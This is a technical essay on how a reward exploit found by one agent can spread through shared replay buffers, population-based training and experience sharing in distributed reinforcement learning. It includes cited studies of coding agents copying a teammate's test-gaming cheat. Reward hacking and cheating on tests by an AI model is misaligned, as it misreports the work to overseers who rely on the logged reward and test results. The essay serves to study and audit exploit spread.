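# Whether a reward exploit found by one agent spreads through shared experience in distributed and population-based reinforcement learning

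## What distributed agents share, and what it means for an exploit to spread

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of an environment (such as a frame of a video game), chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. The policy is usually a neural network, and training changes the network's weights to increase the reward it collects. One machine produces experience slowly, so large systems run hundreds of copies of the environment at once and pool the experience. Other systems train a population of agents in parallel and replace the worse ones with copies of the better ones. Both designs pass what one agent has found to the others.

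The code that computes the reward can be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting a loophole in the reward function instead of solving the intended task. One of its examples is a drone that collects its coverage reward by hovering near users while its battery drains dangerously. The *logged reward* is the number that the system stores with a step. The *intended reward* is the number that the designers would have given had they seen what happened. Training has access only to the logged reward. A *reward exploit* is behaviour that earns high logged reward and low intended reward.

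If one agent among several hundred finds an exploit, whether the others adopt it depends on what they share with that agent. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that plants an exploit in one actor of a shared-replay system and counts how many other policies adopt it. Any estimate has to combine what follows from the algorithms with measurements from related settings, and those measurements apply only loosely.

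### Actors, learner and buffer

In the simplest set-up, a single program plays for a while, updates its weights from what happened, and plays again. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) describes Ape-X, a system that splits playing and updating between actors and a learner. An *actor* is a process that runs a policy in its own copy of the environment and records what happens. A *learner* is a process that updates network weights from recorded experience. The *replay buffer* stores the actors' experience, and the learner samples from it. Its basic unit is the *transition*, a record of one step that contains the state, action, logged reward and next state. A *rollout*, or trajectory, is one complete recorded attempt at a task.

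Horgan and colleagues ran 360 actors and one learner for their Atari games. Each actor fetches the learner's current weights, plays the game and stores its transitions locally. Once it has enough transitions, the actor gives each one a priority, which determines how often the learner will draw it, and sends the batch to the shared buffer. The actor fetches new weights every 400 frames, or about 2.8 seconds.

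The learner runs at its own pace. It samples a batch from the buffer, computes the error in the network's estimates, adjusts the weights and writes new priorities back to the buffer. It occasionally deletes the oldest transitions to keep the buffer within its limit. No step in either loop depends on which actor supplied a transition or how that actor obtained the reward.

What the network estimates is the value of each action, written q(s, a): the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. A recorded transition supplies a target for that estimate. The target is the logged reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′, and the *TD error* (temporal-difference error) is the gap between target and estimate:

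δ = r + γ · max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a)

Here γ is the discount factor, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. If δ is positive, the update increases q(s, a). Ape-X sums three steps of logged reward and estimates the rest, but the principle is the same.

Each actor takes the action with the highest estimated value, except on a fraction ε of its steps, when it acts at random. Its behaviour therefore differs from what the learner's network would do. Horgan and colleagues gave every actor its own fixed ε, ranging from 0.4 for the most exploratory actor to less than 0.001 for the least. The policy that produced a recorded action is the *behaviour policy*, μ, and the policy in training is the *target policy*, π. *Off-policy learning* means training π on actions chosen by a different policy μ. Some methods correct for the mismatch by rescaling each sample by an *importance weight*,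 the ratio π/μ, but Ape-X does not correct its three-step returns this way.

Kapturowski et al., in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, kept this layout and used a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. Their system, R2D2, therefore stores sequences of consecutive steps. They had to deal with a new kind of staleness, because the learner's weights have changed by the time it replays a sequence, and the memory state from the original play no longer fits them. Storing sequences could matter for an exploit that takes several moves, because one sample can then hold most or all of those moves.

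### What passes between agents

The *source actor* is the actor that found the exploit. A *recipient* is a policy that has not performed the exploit itself but shares data or weights with the source actor. The two are much more separate in some systems than in others.

In Ape-X and R2D2, many actors run one network. Their policies are near-copies that differ in how often they act at random and how old their weights are. The design is meant to pass discoveries on. Horgan and colleagues write that high-priority data found "by any actor can benefit the whole system", and their scaling tests fit that claim. Scores rose as they increased the number of actors from 8 to 256 while keeping the number of learning updates the same. Scores were lower when they ran 32 actors and stored every transition eight times, which refreshes the buffer as fast as 256 actors would. In another test, they tracked a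 separate actor that added nothing to the buffer, so all its skill came from experience that other actors had gathered. Horgan and colleagues measured game scores in these tests but did not trace any single trick from the actor that found it to the others.

In a single-network system, spread therefore depends only on whether the one learner learns the exploit. Once it does, every actor receives the new weights at its next refresh, within seconds at Ape-X's settings. No actor learns its own policy, so none can keep one without the exploit.

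Distinct learners can also draw on a common buffer or on each other's rollouts, as some language models do when they train on one another's sampled answers. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay*, Schmitt, Hessel and Simonyan (2019) shared experience across a hyperparameter sweep of nine agents, which trained at once with different learning rates and different bonuses for random behaviour. Each agent had its own weights, so their policies could differ substantially. Pooling their experience without precautions did worse than using no replay at all. Sharing helped once Schmitt and colleagues added a trust region, a rule that leaves out transitions generated by a policy too far from the agent's own. After 50 million steps, the best agents in the sharing sweep had a median score of 370% of human level across 57 Atari games, against 233% for a sweep with separate replay. Some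 of that gain may simply come from having nine agents contribute to the buffer. The failure without precautions is more informative about exploits, because it shows that access to another agent's experience does not guarantee that a learner can benefit from it.

In the third arrangement, *population-based training* (PBT), agents share weights. Many agents train in parallel, and altered copies of strong agents periodically replace weak ones. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) used populations of 10 to 80 agents for reinforcement learning and judged strength by recent episode rewards. They considered it an advantage that agents "lucky in environment exploration are quickly propagated to more workers". If the score is the logged reward, an agent that finds a successful exploit is lucky in the same sense. The exploit can then spread without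 agents sharing any transitions, because the copied network already has the behaviour.

Real systems mix these designs, so an auditor who closes one route may leave another open. Each member of Jaderberg and colleagues' populations was a distributed agent, and Schmitt and colleagues improved their scores further by adding PBT to their trust region method.

### The finish/loop example

A toy case makes the quantities concrete. In one state the agent has two actions, "finish" and "loop", and either one ends the episode.

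| Action | Logged reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| finish | 1 | 1 |
| loop | 5 | 0 |

The source actor loops 90% of the time. The recipient has not yet looped, but its policy gives "loop" a probability of 1%. The source averages 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 in logged reward per episode and 0.1 in intended reward. The recipient can expect 1.04 logged and 0.99 intended. If the recipient came to behave like the source, its logged reward would more than quadruple while its intended reward fell by about 90%, so a dashboard that plots only logged reward would show a large improvement.

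At 1%, the recipient would also choose "loop" on its own about once in a hundred visits, which is one reason spread and independent discovery are easy to confuse.

The gap between 90% and 1% is consistent with separate learners, or with two members of a population before any copying. Ape-X's exploration rates alone could not produce it. If the shared network prefers "finish", the most exploratory actor loops on 20% of its visits (half of its random moves) and the least exploratory on about 0.03%. To loop 90% of the time, an actor in such a system would have to run a script or a different set of weights.

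The example also assumes that the system stores rewards unmodified. On Atari, Horgan and colleagues clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1 before storing it. With clipping, "loop" and "finish" would both go into the buffer as 1, so the stored rewards would not lead the learner to prefer the exploit. Clipping does not protect against an exploit that collects a small reward repeatedly.

### Four stages of spread

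"The exploit spread" can mean several things, and they call for different measurements.

*Exposure* is the share of a recipient's training samples that contain the exploit. It should count only samples the learner draws and uses, because a buffer can hold thousands of "loop" transitions that a given learner seldom samples, or that a filter such as Schmitt and colleagues' trust region removes from the update.

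The stage after exposure is a *raised value estimate*. In the example there is no next state, so the TD error is the logged reward minus the current estimate. If the recipient starts with q(loop) = 0, its first "loop" sample gives an error of 5 and the estimate rises. A policy that picks the action with the highest value switches to looping only when this estimate exceeds the one for "finish", which is near 1. If the estimate rises from 0 to 0.8 and stays there, the exploit has changed the estimate but not which action the policy prefers. Some learners adjust action probabilities directly and keep no separate estimate for each action. For them, the equivalent stage is the change that a "loop" sample makes to the probability of looping.

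*Adoption* means that the recipient performs the exploit when given the chance. This can be tested directly by putting the recipient in a state where the exploit is available many times and counting how often it performs it. A rise from 1% to 3% takes many more trials to distinguish from noise than a rise from 1% to 90%. Copying the weights of an agent that already performs the exploit makes the recipient adopt it in a single step, without exposure to the exploit or a gradual rise in the recipient's value estimates.

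In the last stage, *similar behaviour in new situations*, the recipient looks for or ends up in a comparable loop in a level where nobody has recorded one. This is the worst outcome for whoever runs the system, because deleting the original transitions or repairing the bug may not undo the behaviour.

An exploit can stop at any of these points. The clearest demonstrations come from language-model agents that read each other's work while their weights stay fixed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass, and forbade them to write code around the test. Among agents running the same OpenAI model, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When shown an accepted cheat,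 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so it was exposed to the exploit but did not adopt it.

Vaid's results on new problems are mixed. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat in their first record, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. Both problems were in one conversation, so the first cheat was still in the agent's context. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, and most of the difference had gone. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission was labelled "accepted", 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, but none of 3,055 did on the second.

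Adoption also varies widely between recipients. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models by reinforcement learning until they learned to trick an automated checker, then showed their passing programs to fourteen other models as reference material. When models saw ten such programs, the share of submissions containing a confirmed cheat ranged from zero for some models to about 85% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 stayed at 0.4%. Hu and colleagues caution that a low rate can mean that a model failed to recognise or implement the trick, or that it declined to use it. The same ambiguity would apply to a recipient in a shared-replay system that kept drawing "loop" samples and never looped.

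None of these percentages carries over to a replay buffer. A language model that reads a cheat in its prompt can imitate it at once, with no change to its weights, so these experiments have no counterpart to the second stage. In a shared-replay system, a cheat in the buffer can change an agent's behavior only through updates to its weights. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat that enters a training set produces lasting misalignment.

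## Estimating how much training data one exploiting actor supplies

An auditor can estimate exposure to an exploit from a system's settings before running any test. The estimate depends on the source actor's share of incoming data, how long a transition stays in the buffer, how many times the learner draws it, and how the sampling rule weights surprising data. The auditor cannot tell from this estimate whether a recipient will adopt the exploit.

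Ape-X on Atari is a convenient worked example because Horgan and colleagues published nearly all the rates. The exposure figures below are calculated from published settings, and nobody has measured them.

### The source's share under uniform sampling

Ape-X's 360 actors together add about 12,500 transitions a second, or about 35 each. If every transition from one actor contains the exploit, the exploit makes up 1/360 of the incoming data, or 0.28%. Usually only some of them will, and an exploit that occurs in one step out of 50 makes up about 0.006%. Three-step returns raise this share somewhat, because a single reward enters the targets of up to three overlapping transitions.

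The actors add 12,500 transitions per second to a buffer that holds about 2 million and discards the oldest first, so each transition stays for 2,000,000 / 12,500 = 160 seconds. The learner draws 19 batches of 512 per second, or about 9,700 transitions, so the average transition is drawn 9,700 / 12,500 = 0.78 times before it leaves. If the learner sampled uniformly, about 46% of transitions would leave without being drawn. The older single-agent baseline in *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) replayed each transition eight times on average.

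In Ape-X, an exploit that one actor performs once by chance could easily leave the buffer without being sampled, but an actor that performs it continually supplies about 27 samples a second even under uniform sampling.

A bigger buffer changes neither one actor's share of the data nor the average number of times the learner draws each transition. Doubling the capacity would keep each transition for 320 seconds, but the learner would draw it half as often per second. The number of actors affects both figures. With 8 actors, each still producing data at the same rate, one actor would supply 12.5% of the buffer, and the learner would draw each transition about 35 times. Adding actors reduces each one's share but gives the system more chances to find the exploit.

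Using fewer actors and storing copies of their transitions raises each actor's share of the buffer. One actor supplied 3.1% of the buffer in the run with 32 actors and eight copies of each transition, compared with 0.39% in the run with 256 actors. Horgan and colleagues attributed the lower scores with 32 actors to less diverse data, and noted that adding copies sometimes made performance worse.

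Eight copies of one exploit rollout give the learner eight times as many chances to draw it but no new information about it. An auditor should therefore count distinct rollouts as well as samples. The test did not involve exploits, so it does not show whether a learner picks up a frequently copied exploit more readily or learns it only for a narrower set of states.

### How prioritised replay changes the share

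Ape-X does not sample uniformly. It uses prioritised replay, a method from Schaul and colleagues that draws a transition more often when the network predicted its outcome badly. The probability of drawing transition k is

P(k) = p_k^α / Σ p_i^α, with p_k = |TD error of k|

where the sum runs over everything in the buffer. The exponent α sets the strength of the preference: α = 0 gives uniform sampling, and α = 1 makes the probability proportional to the error. Ape-X uses 0.6. In the original method, a small constant added to each error keeps perfectly predicted transitions from dropping out altogether.

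A new exploit ranks high under this rule, because its logged reward is far from what the network expects. Suppose the source supplies a fraction f of the buffer and its TD errors are R times everyone else's. Then

exposure = f·R^α / (f·R^α + 1 − f)

With f = 1/360 and α = 0.6, a tenfold error means the exploiting actor supplies 3.98 / (3.98 + 359), or 1.1%, of samples. A hundredfold error raises this to 4.2%.

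| Source's TD error relative to the rest | Share of samples | Samples per second | Share after the β correction | Share after also counting error size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 0.28% | 27 | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 10 times | 1.1% | 106 | 0.63% | 6% |
| 100 times | 4.2% | 410 | 1.4% | 59% |

The fourth column allows for a correction that is part of the method. Drawing some transitions more often than they occurred biases the value estimates, so the learner multiplies each update by a weight

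w_k = (1 / (N·P(k)))^β

where N is the number of stored transitions. It then divides by the largest weight, so that the correction only ever shrinks an update. These weights correct for how often the learner draws a transition. They have nothing to do with which policy chose the action, so they are separate from the importance weight π/μ.

At β = 1 the correction is complete, and the source's weighted share returns to 0.28%. Ape-X sets β to 0.4, so a sample with ten times the usual error counts 0.58 times as much as an ordinary one, and one with a hundred times the error counts 0.33 times as much. Schaul and colleagues raised β to 1 over the course of training. On a few games they also tried full correction from the start, which slowed early learning but lowered the risk of settling too soon on a poor policy. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*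 (2026) sets out the same priorities for language models, with a β that rises to 1.

The correction is weaker than it looks because the size of an update also depends on the TD error. The last column multiplies each sample's weight by its error. By that measure, a source with a hundredfold error accounts for more than half of the total, and would still account for 22% with β = 1. So an exploit can have considerably more influence than a 4% sample share suggests. These figures are rough because they ignore differences in how strongly each state affects the network. Ape-X also caps the norm of each batch's gradient at 40, which limits how far one batch can move the weights.

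The calculation also assumes that the other actors' transitions all have equal errors. In the Atari games that Schaul and colleagues examined, the distribution of errors became heavy-tailed as training went on, so some ordinary transitions will also have large errors and reduce the exploit's share of draws. The operator can avoid this assumption by summing p^α over the source's stored transitions and dividing by the total for the buffer. Ape-X supports this because each transition's key records the actor and step it came from. The operator could also measure the source's share directly by logging the keys that the learner draws.

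Some experimental evidence suggests that prioritisation can help an agent learn from a very rare reward. Schaul and colleagues tested this in Blind Cliffwalk, a small environment where an agent must take up to 16 correct actions in a row to earn a reward, and any wrong action ends the episode. They filled the memory with every possible sequence of actions. At the largest size, it held 131,070 transitions, only one of which carried a reward. With prioritised sampling, the agent needed far fewer updates to learn the correct values than with uniform sampling, by several orders of magnitude on the harder versions. The reward was the intended one and the memory did not change during learning, but the sampling rule does not distinguish a rare success from a rare exploit.

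A rank-based variant of the method could greatly increase exposure. It ranks all transitions by error and sets each one's priority to 1/rank. Schaul and colleagues expected this to be more robust because a single huge error cannot dominate, but it also gives a big advantage to transitions whose errors are only slightly larger than the rest. If all of one actor's transitions in a buffer of Ape-X's size ranked above everyone else's, they would make up about 16% of samples at α = 0.7, the value chosen for this variant. Proportional sampling, which uses the error directly, reaches 16% only when that actor's errors are over 1,000 times larger than the others'.

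An exploit's share of the training data also depends on the priority given to new transitions. In the original method, every new transition enters at the highest priority seen so far, so an exploit gets no advantage over other new data. Horgan and colleagues dropped this rule because, with hundreds of actors, it would have made the learner focus on the newest data. Ape-X's actors compute TD errors before sending data, so a surprising exploit enters with higher priority than ordinary transitions.

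### Clipping, rescaling and sequences

Reward clipping limits the TD error that an exploit can produce. Suppose a scripted source in the finish/loop example loops 90% of the time, so that "loop" makes up 0.25% of incoming data. If ordinary TD errors are about 0.1, an unclipped logged reward of 5 against an estimate of 0 gives an error 50 times the usual one, and "loop" makes up 2.6% of samples. Clipping the reward to 1 reduces the error to 10 times the usual one and the share of samples to 1.0%, which is still above the 0.25% share of incoming data.

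It also distorts the task. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, give the example of bowling, where an agent trained on clipped rewards cannot tell one fallen pin from ten. They left rewards unclipped and compressed the value estimates with the function

h(z) = sign(z)·(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz

where ε is a small constant, 0.01 in their system, and is unrelated to the exploration rate. In the toy example h turns the values 5 and 1 into about 1.5 and 0.42. "Loop" is now only 3.5 times as good as "finish" instead of 5 times, but it is still better. Pohlen and colleagues proved that the best policy stays the same when the environment is deterministic. An exploit that pays more than honest play therefore keeps its advantage, which clipping might have removed.

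Kapturowski et al. used this kind of rescaling in R2D2 in place of clipping. R2D2 also needs a priority for a whole sequence of 80 steps, and it mixes the largest TD error in the sequence with the average:

p = 0.9 · max|δ| + 0.1 · mean|δ|

R2D2 deliberately weights a sequence's priority toward its largest error. If one step in the sequence has an error 100 times larger than the other 79, the sequence's priority is about 90 times that of an ordinary sequence. Under a plain average, it would be just over twice as high. With R2D2's priority exponent of 0.9, that sequence is about 58 times as likely to be sampled as an ordinary one. If one actor in 360 produced only such sequences, they would make up about 14% of samples, compared with 4.2% for an Ape-X source whose every transition had a hundredfold error. Rescaling would shrink the errors and lower the 14% figure, but a single step with a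 large payoff can still be enough to bring the whole sequence into training.

### How long high exposure lasts

High priority is usually temporary. As q(loop) approaches 5, the error on "loop" samples shrinks, the learner writes back lower priorities, and the source's share of samples falls towards 0.28%. A repetitive loop may be easier to predict than ordinary play, and if its error were a tenth of the usual, the share would fall to 0.07%. A low share late in training may therefore mean that the learner has already picked up the exploit, so an auditor needs to track the share over time, starting when the source first uses the exploit.

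Two things slow the decline. First, the buffer updates priorities only for transitions the learner draws, so the rest keep their old, high values. Second, an exploit that gives rewards at random never becomes predictable. If a glitch awards 50 points on one attempt in ten, the network can learn the average of 5 but will be wrong on every attempt, so the priority stays high. Schaul and colleagues list noisy rewards among the cases where TD error is a poor guide to what an agent can still learn.

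The removal rule limits how long a transition stays in the buffer. On Atari, Ape-X checks the buffer every 100 learning steps, or about every five seconds, and deletes the oldest excess transitions regardless of priority. If the exploiting actor stops and no other actor has started exploiting, the exploit data is gone from the buffer in a little under three minutes, though the network's weights may have changed by then.

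Ape-X DPG, the version for continuous control tasks such as making a simulated body walk, instead deletes transitions at random, with probability proportional to p^−0.4, so those with larger errors tend to last longer. With 64 actors together adding about 14,000 transitions a second to a buffer of 1 million, an ordinary transition lasts about 71 seconds on average. One with ten times the usual error lasts about three minutes, and one with a hundred times the usual error lasts about seven and a half.

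Longer survival also multiplies the effect of prioritised sampling. A transition with ten times the usual error is sampled 4 times as often per second and stays in the buffer 2.5 times as long, so the learner draws it 10 times as often overall. One actor among 64 that produced such transitions would supply about 14% of samples, compared with 6% under oldest-first removal. Both figures assume that the transitions' priority stays high, but a predictable exploit's priority would fall. Horgan and colleagues did not test which removal rule works better, but priority-based removal is clearly riskier for an exploit with random payouts.

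### Buffers that set space aside for successes

Some systems keep a separate store of good episodes, so a source's share of training can differ from its share of the data. Luo and Li (2020), in *Dynamic Experience Replay*, trained simulated robots to fit parts together, using a variant of Ape-X with six replay buffers. Each worker sends every finished episode to a random buffer and also copies successful episodes to a common pool. Periodically, each buffer picks a random episode from the pool and stores it in a reserved zone of 20,000 transitions, 1% of the buffer's capacity.

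This helped in most of the configurations Luo and Li tried. On a peg-in-hole task without human demonstrations, training reached a similar success rate nearly twice as fast. An exploit that passes the success check would benefit in the same way. Real successes are rare early in training, so one actor with a false success could fill most of the pool while producing a small fraction of all episodes. The copies then go to all six buffers. If exploit episodes filled the reserved zones and had ten times the usual error, they would make up about 4% of samples at α = 0.6, whatever the number of workers.

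The robot succeeds when it brings the part within a small distance of its goal, which earns a large bonus. Luo and Li anticipated that the robot might loiter near the goal to collect reward, and discouraged this by making the reward at each step the negative of the distance. This protects the reward function, but the pool has no further check of its own.

A fixed quota works similarly. Pohlen and colleagues drew 25% of every training batch from a buffer of expert demonstrations, which they filled before training and never emptied. If one demonstration in five contained an exploit and the learner drew them equally often, 5% of training samples would contain it throughout training. Their method also trains the network to imitate the single highest-scoring demonstration, which could well be one that exploits the scoring.

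Separate learners that send each other data can have much higher exposure than the learner in Ape-X. Souza, Ramos and Ralha (2019), in *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had two agents learn to balance a pole on a cart and exchange up to 128 transitions after each episode. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, so the partner can supply 39% of an agent's new data, and more while episodes are still short. In one version, the sender chose what to share by its own TD errors, and the transitions entered the recipient's buffer at maximum priority. In that version, 26 of 100 agents failed to master the task within 1,000 episodes, compared with none of the agents that trained alone. Souza and colleagues suspect that the constant supply of top-priority data kept agents from replaying their older experience.

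The amount of exploit data a sender shares depends on whether transitions are selected by its own prediction errors or the recipient's. A sender that has mastered an exploit predicts its reward well, so if its own errors are used, it would seldom select those transitions, even if the recipient would predict them poorly. It would send the most exploit data while it was still learning the exploit.

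### What happens once the learner switches

The source is the only actor supplying exploit data until the shared network assigns the exploit a higher value than the alternatives. Ape-X's actors pick up the new weights within about 2.8 seconds and take about 1.4 seconds to fill a batch of 50 transitions for the buffer. The learner queues less than a second's worth of batches, so it can be training on exploit data from all 360 actors within roughly five seconds of that change.

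In the finish/loop state, Ape-X's actors move at random on an average of 6% of steps. Before the switch, the actors together choose "loop" by chance on about 3% of their visits. Afterwards they choose it on about 97%. The toy case is limited because its exploit takes one easy move, so random exploration supplies more of it than any single actor would. One actor's discovery matters most for exploits that need a series of unlikely moves.

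Sixteen seconds after the switch, about a tenth of the buffer's contents date from after it, and by 160 seconds nearly all of them do. Shutting down the original exploiting actor at that point removes only 1/360 of the supply. Oldest-first removal would have cleared the exploit if that actor had stopped earlier, but now it deletes the data from honest play, and the only new "finish" transitions come from random moves.

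Separate learners that share a buffer go through this more slowly, because each adopts the exploit independently. When nine agents contribute equally to the pool, as in Schmitt and colleagues' sweep, the first exploiting agent supplies up to 11% of the data, and each new adopter adds up to another 11%, which increases the remaining agents' exposure to the exploit.

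## Judging whether a value-based learner will adopt another actor's exploit

A value-based learner estimates the value of every action and takes the one with the highest estimate. Its update rule gives no protection against another actor's exploit, because it counts rewards earned by other actors in full. In experiments, deep networks that learn only from another agent's data usually play badly, so they may fail to reproduce the exploit. This offers much less protection when the learner has its own actors, because they try the exploit and receive the reward.

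### The update ignores who chose the action

Q-learning moves the estimate for a recorded action part of the way towards its target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracketed term is the TD error, and α here is the step size, not the priority exponent. Neither π nor μ appears in the rule, so a recipient that picks "loop" once in a hundred visits makes the same update as one that picks it half the time.

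Take a recipient with Q(finish) = 1, Q(loop) = 0 and a step size of 0.1. It has never looped, and it draws three of the source's "loop" transitions:

| "Loop" sample | TD error | Q(loop) afterwards | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 5 | 0.5 | finish |
| second | 4.5 | 0.95 | finish |
| third | 4.05 | 1.36 | loop |

After n samples the estimate is 5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), so the number of samples needed to overtake honest play depends on how much more reward the exploit earns. An exploit with a logged reward of 1.1, against 1 for honest play, takes 23 samples. Under the square-root rescaling that Pohlen and colleagues used, the original exploit takes four samples, and with clipped rewards the estimate for "loop" never overtakes the estimate for honest play.

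A real network will not switch after exactly three samples, because its learning rate is much smaller (0.0000625 in Ape-X) and every update also shifts the estimates for similar states. Those shifts could speed up or delay the switch.

Theory predicts that a learner that stores its values in a table will eventually adopt the exploit. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) restates the standard result that Q-learning converges to the optimal value function if the learner can sample every possible transition and never stops updating. "Optimal" here refers to logged reward, so Q(loop) converges to 5. The paper also proves that, with a fixed buffer, the estimates converge to the optimal values for the environment that the buffer's records describe. One actor's exploit is part of that environment however small its share of the data, so a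 small share delays adoption but does not prevent it.

A value-based learner can overestimate an exploit whose reward is random. Suppose the glitch yields 50 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. If the buffer holds only one attempt, and that attempt happened to succeed, the learner's estimate moves toward 50 instead of the true average of 5.

### How the payoff changes earlier choices

Most exploits take more than one move, so the recipient also has to learn the moves that lead to the reward. For example, a corridor state could come before the finish/loop state. In the corridor, "leave" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while "enter" gives no reward and leads to the finish/loop state. With γ = 0.99, a recipient that has not learned the exploit values "enter" at 0.99, so its greedy choice is to leave.

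The source's first two "loop" samples change nothing in the corridor, because the target for "enter" uses the highest value in the next state, which is still the 1 for "finish". The third sample raises that highest value to 1.36 and the target for "enter" to 1.34. One more replay of an "enter" transition then raises its estimate from 0.99 to about 1.03, and the recipient now goes in. Using one estimate to update another is called bootstrapping.

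These one-step targets don't depend on which actor recorded the "enter" transition. An honest actor that went in and finished recorded the same next state, so its data now helps lead the recipient to the exploit. An auditor who counts only "loop" transitions will miss this contribution.

Ape-X's three-step returns, by contrast, count the rewards that followed the recorded action, whatever the recipient would have done next. If the source enters and then loops, the return for "enter" is 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, even while the recipient still has Q(loop) = 0. A single sample raises the recipient's value for "enter" to 1.39. The recipient would then enter the finish/loop state and choose "finish", because it has not yet learned to value the loop. Each such visit returns only 0.99, but it would take 35 of them to make "leave" the better choice again.

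Horgan and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the off-policy correction could in theory harm the value estimates. Importance weighting would multiply the influence of the source's "loop" step on "enter" by 0.01/0.9, or about 1%. It would not change the update of "loop" itself, because a one-step Q-learning update needs no such weight. Leaving out the correction can also hinder an exploit, because a good move gets a low return if an exploratory actor makes a random mistake later within the three steps.

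In Ape-X, the value of a payoff spreads slowly back through a long exploit. The learner estimates the value of the later state with an older copy of its network, the target network, which it refreshes every 2,500 batches, or about every 132 seconds. For an exploit of 30 moves with one payoff at the end, one-step targets would need 29 refreshes, or just over an hour, to carry the payoff's value back to the first move. Three-step returns cut this to nine refreshes, or about 20 minutes. The buffer discards data much sooner than that, so the source would have to keep performing the exploit throughout. These times assume that the network learns each move separately. If it generalises from one move to the move before, the value can spread faster.

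### Networks that learn only from another agent's play

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well one network learns from data that is good enough to train another. They trained pairs of agents with Double DQN, a deep-network form of Q-learning close to the one in Ape-X. The active agent played the game and filled the buffer. The passive agent never acted during training, but it had the same architecture and updated on the same batches in the same order. The two networks differed only in their random starting weights.

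They ran these tandems on 57 Atari games for 200 million steps each and tested both agents every million steps. The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from the same data that the active one learned from successfully. The same gap appeared on small control tasks, on a set of simplified Atari games and, with an untuned version of R2D2, on three full Atari games. Pong was an exception. It has only three actions, and in many of its states a wrong move does no lasting harm.

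After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, averaged over the games. The passive network also strongly overestimated some action values in about 12 of the 57 games, and these overestimates grew during training.

The 75% disagreement does not imply a one-in-four chance of adoption, because several actions in an Atari game are often about equally good, and two networks can disagree with little effect on the score. An exploit that yields five times the reward of honest play should stand out more clearly, though Ostrovski and colleagues did not break down the disagreement by how much reward was at stake.

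They then varied the set-up to find the cause:

| Change to the tandem | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| The active agent explores more | It comes closer to the active agent's score |
| The passive agent draws on a larger buffer | It falls behind more slowly, but still falls behind |
| The passive agent uses the active agent's targets | Over-estimation disappears, but most of the gap remains |
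| The passive agent makes more updates on the same data | It does worse |
| It shares every network layer but the last with the active agent | It matches the active agent |
| It gets 10–20% of its data from its own play | The gap shrinks substantially |
| It gets half its data from its own play | The gap disappears |

In one variation, they trained an agent normally, copied it, and froze the original. The frozen agent kept playing, and the copy trained on that play. Because the copy started with the same weights, the data was what its own initial policy would have produced, yet its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games.

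### Why the passive agent plays badly

Fujimoto and colleagues had already found a gap of this kind with a simulated hopping robot. In their version both agents learned from the same buffer while only one acted, and the passive agent did worse in every trial. They attribute this to *extrapolation error*, in which the network assigns unrealistic values to actions that the data does not cover and the learner uses those values in its targets. They name three sources. The buffer may contain nothing similar to the action. It may contain too few attempts to show how often each outcome follows. Even with enough data, the learner trains mostly on situations that the other agent visits, so its estimates can be poor in the situations its own policy would reach.

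An agent that acts can correct an over-estimate by taking the action, getting a worse result than it estimated and lowering the estimate. A passive agent can't make this correction because it never takes the action itself.

Ostrovski and colleagues agree about the extrapolation but give bootstrapping a smaller role. They repeated the copying test without bootstrapping, training the network to predict the total reward that followed each recorded action. Its predictions for the recorded play became accurate, but its own play still collapsed. They conclude that the error arises when a flexible network generalises wrongly to actions that seldom appear in the data, and that bootstrapping only makes it larger.

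Whether a passive recipient adopts an exploit depends partly on which of its value estimates are wrong. In the tandem, both networks gave similar values to the actions that the active agent preferred, and diverged on the rest. If the source loops 90% of the time, "loop" is the best-recorded action in its state, so a passive recipient would probably learn that looping is worth about 5. The exploit would then reach the stage of a raised value estimate. Adoption could still fail, because the recipient may give an even higher value to some action that nobody recorded. This is an inference from the tandem results, since Ostrovski and colleagues measured whole-game scores and did not track individual exploits. A short exploit might survive in an agent that otherwise plays poorly, but one that needs dozens of exact moves probably would not.

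### The learner's own actors try the exploit

Suppose the finish/loop state has a third action, "jump", which gives no reward and is absent from the buffer. A network has learned Q(loop) = 5 from the source and wrongly extrapolates Q(jump) = 6. A passive learner keeps preferring "jump". A learner with actors tries it, and with a step size of 0.1 the estimate falls to 5.4 and then to 4.86. The learner now prefers "loop", because its own experience has corrected the error that kept it from the exploit.

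The recipient's estimate for "loop" reached 1.36 on borrowed data, and three loops of its own raise it to 2.34. If "loop" had given no reward, three trials would have lowered the estimate to 0.99, and the recipient would have gone back to "finish". The learner's own actors thus filter out rewards that do not recur, such as those from a corrupted record or a lucky draw. They do not protect against a reward exploit, because the faulty reward code rewards them just as it rewarded the source.

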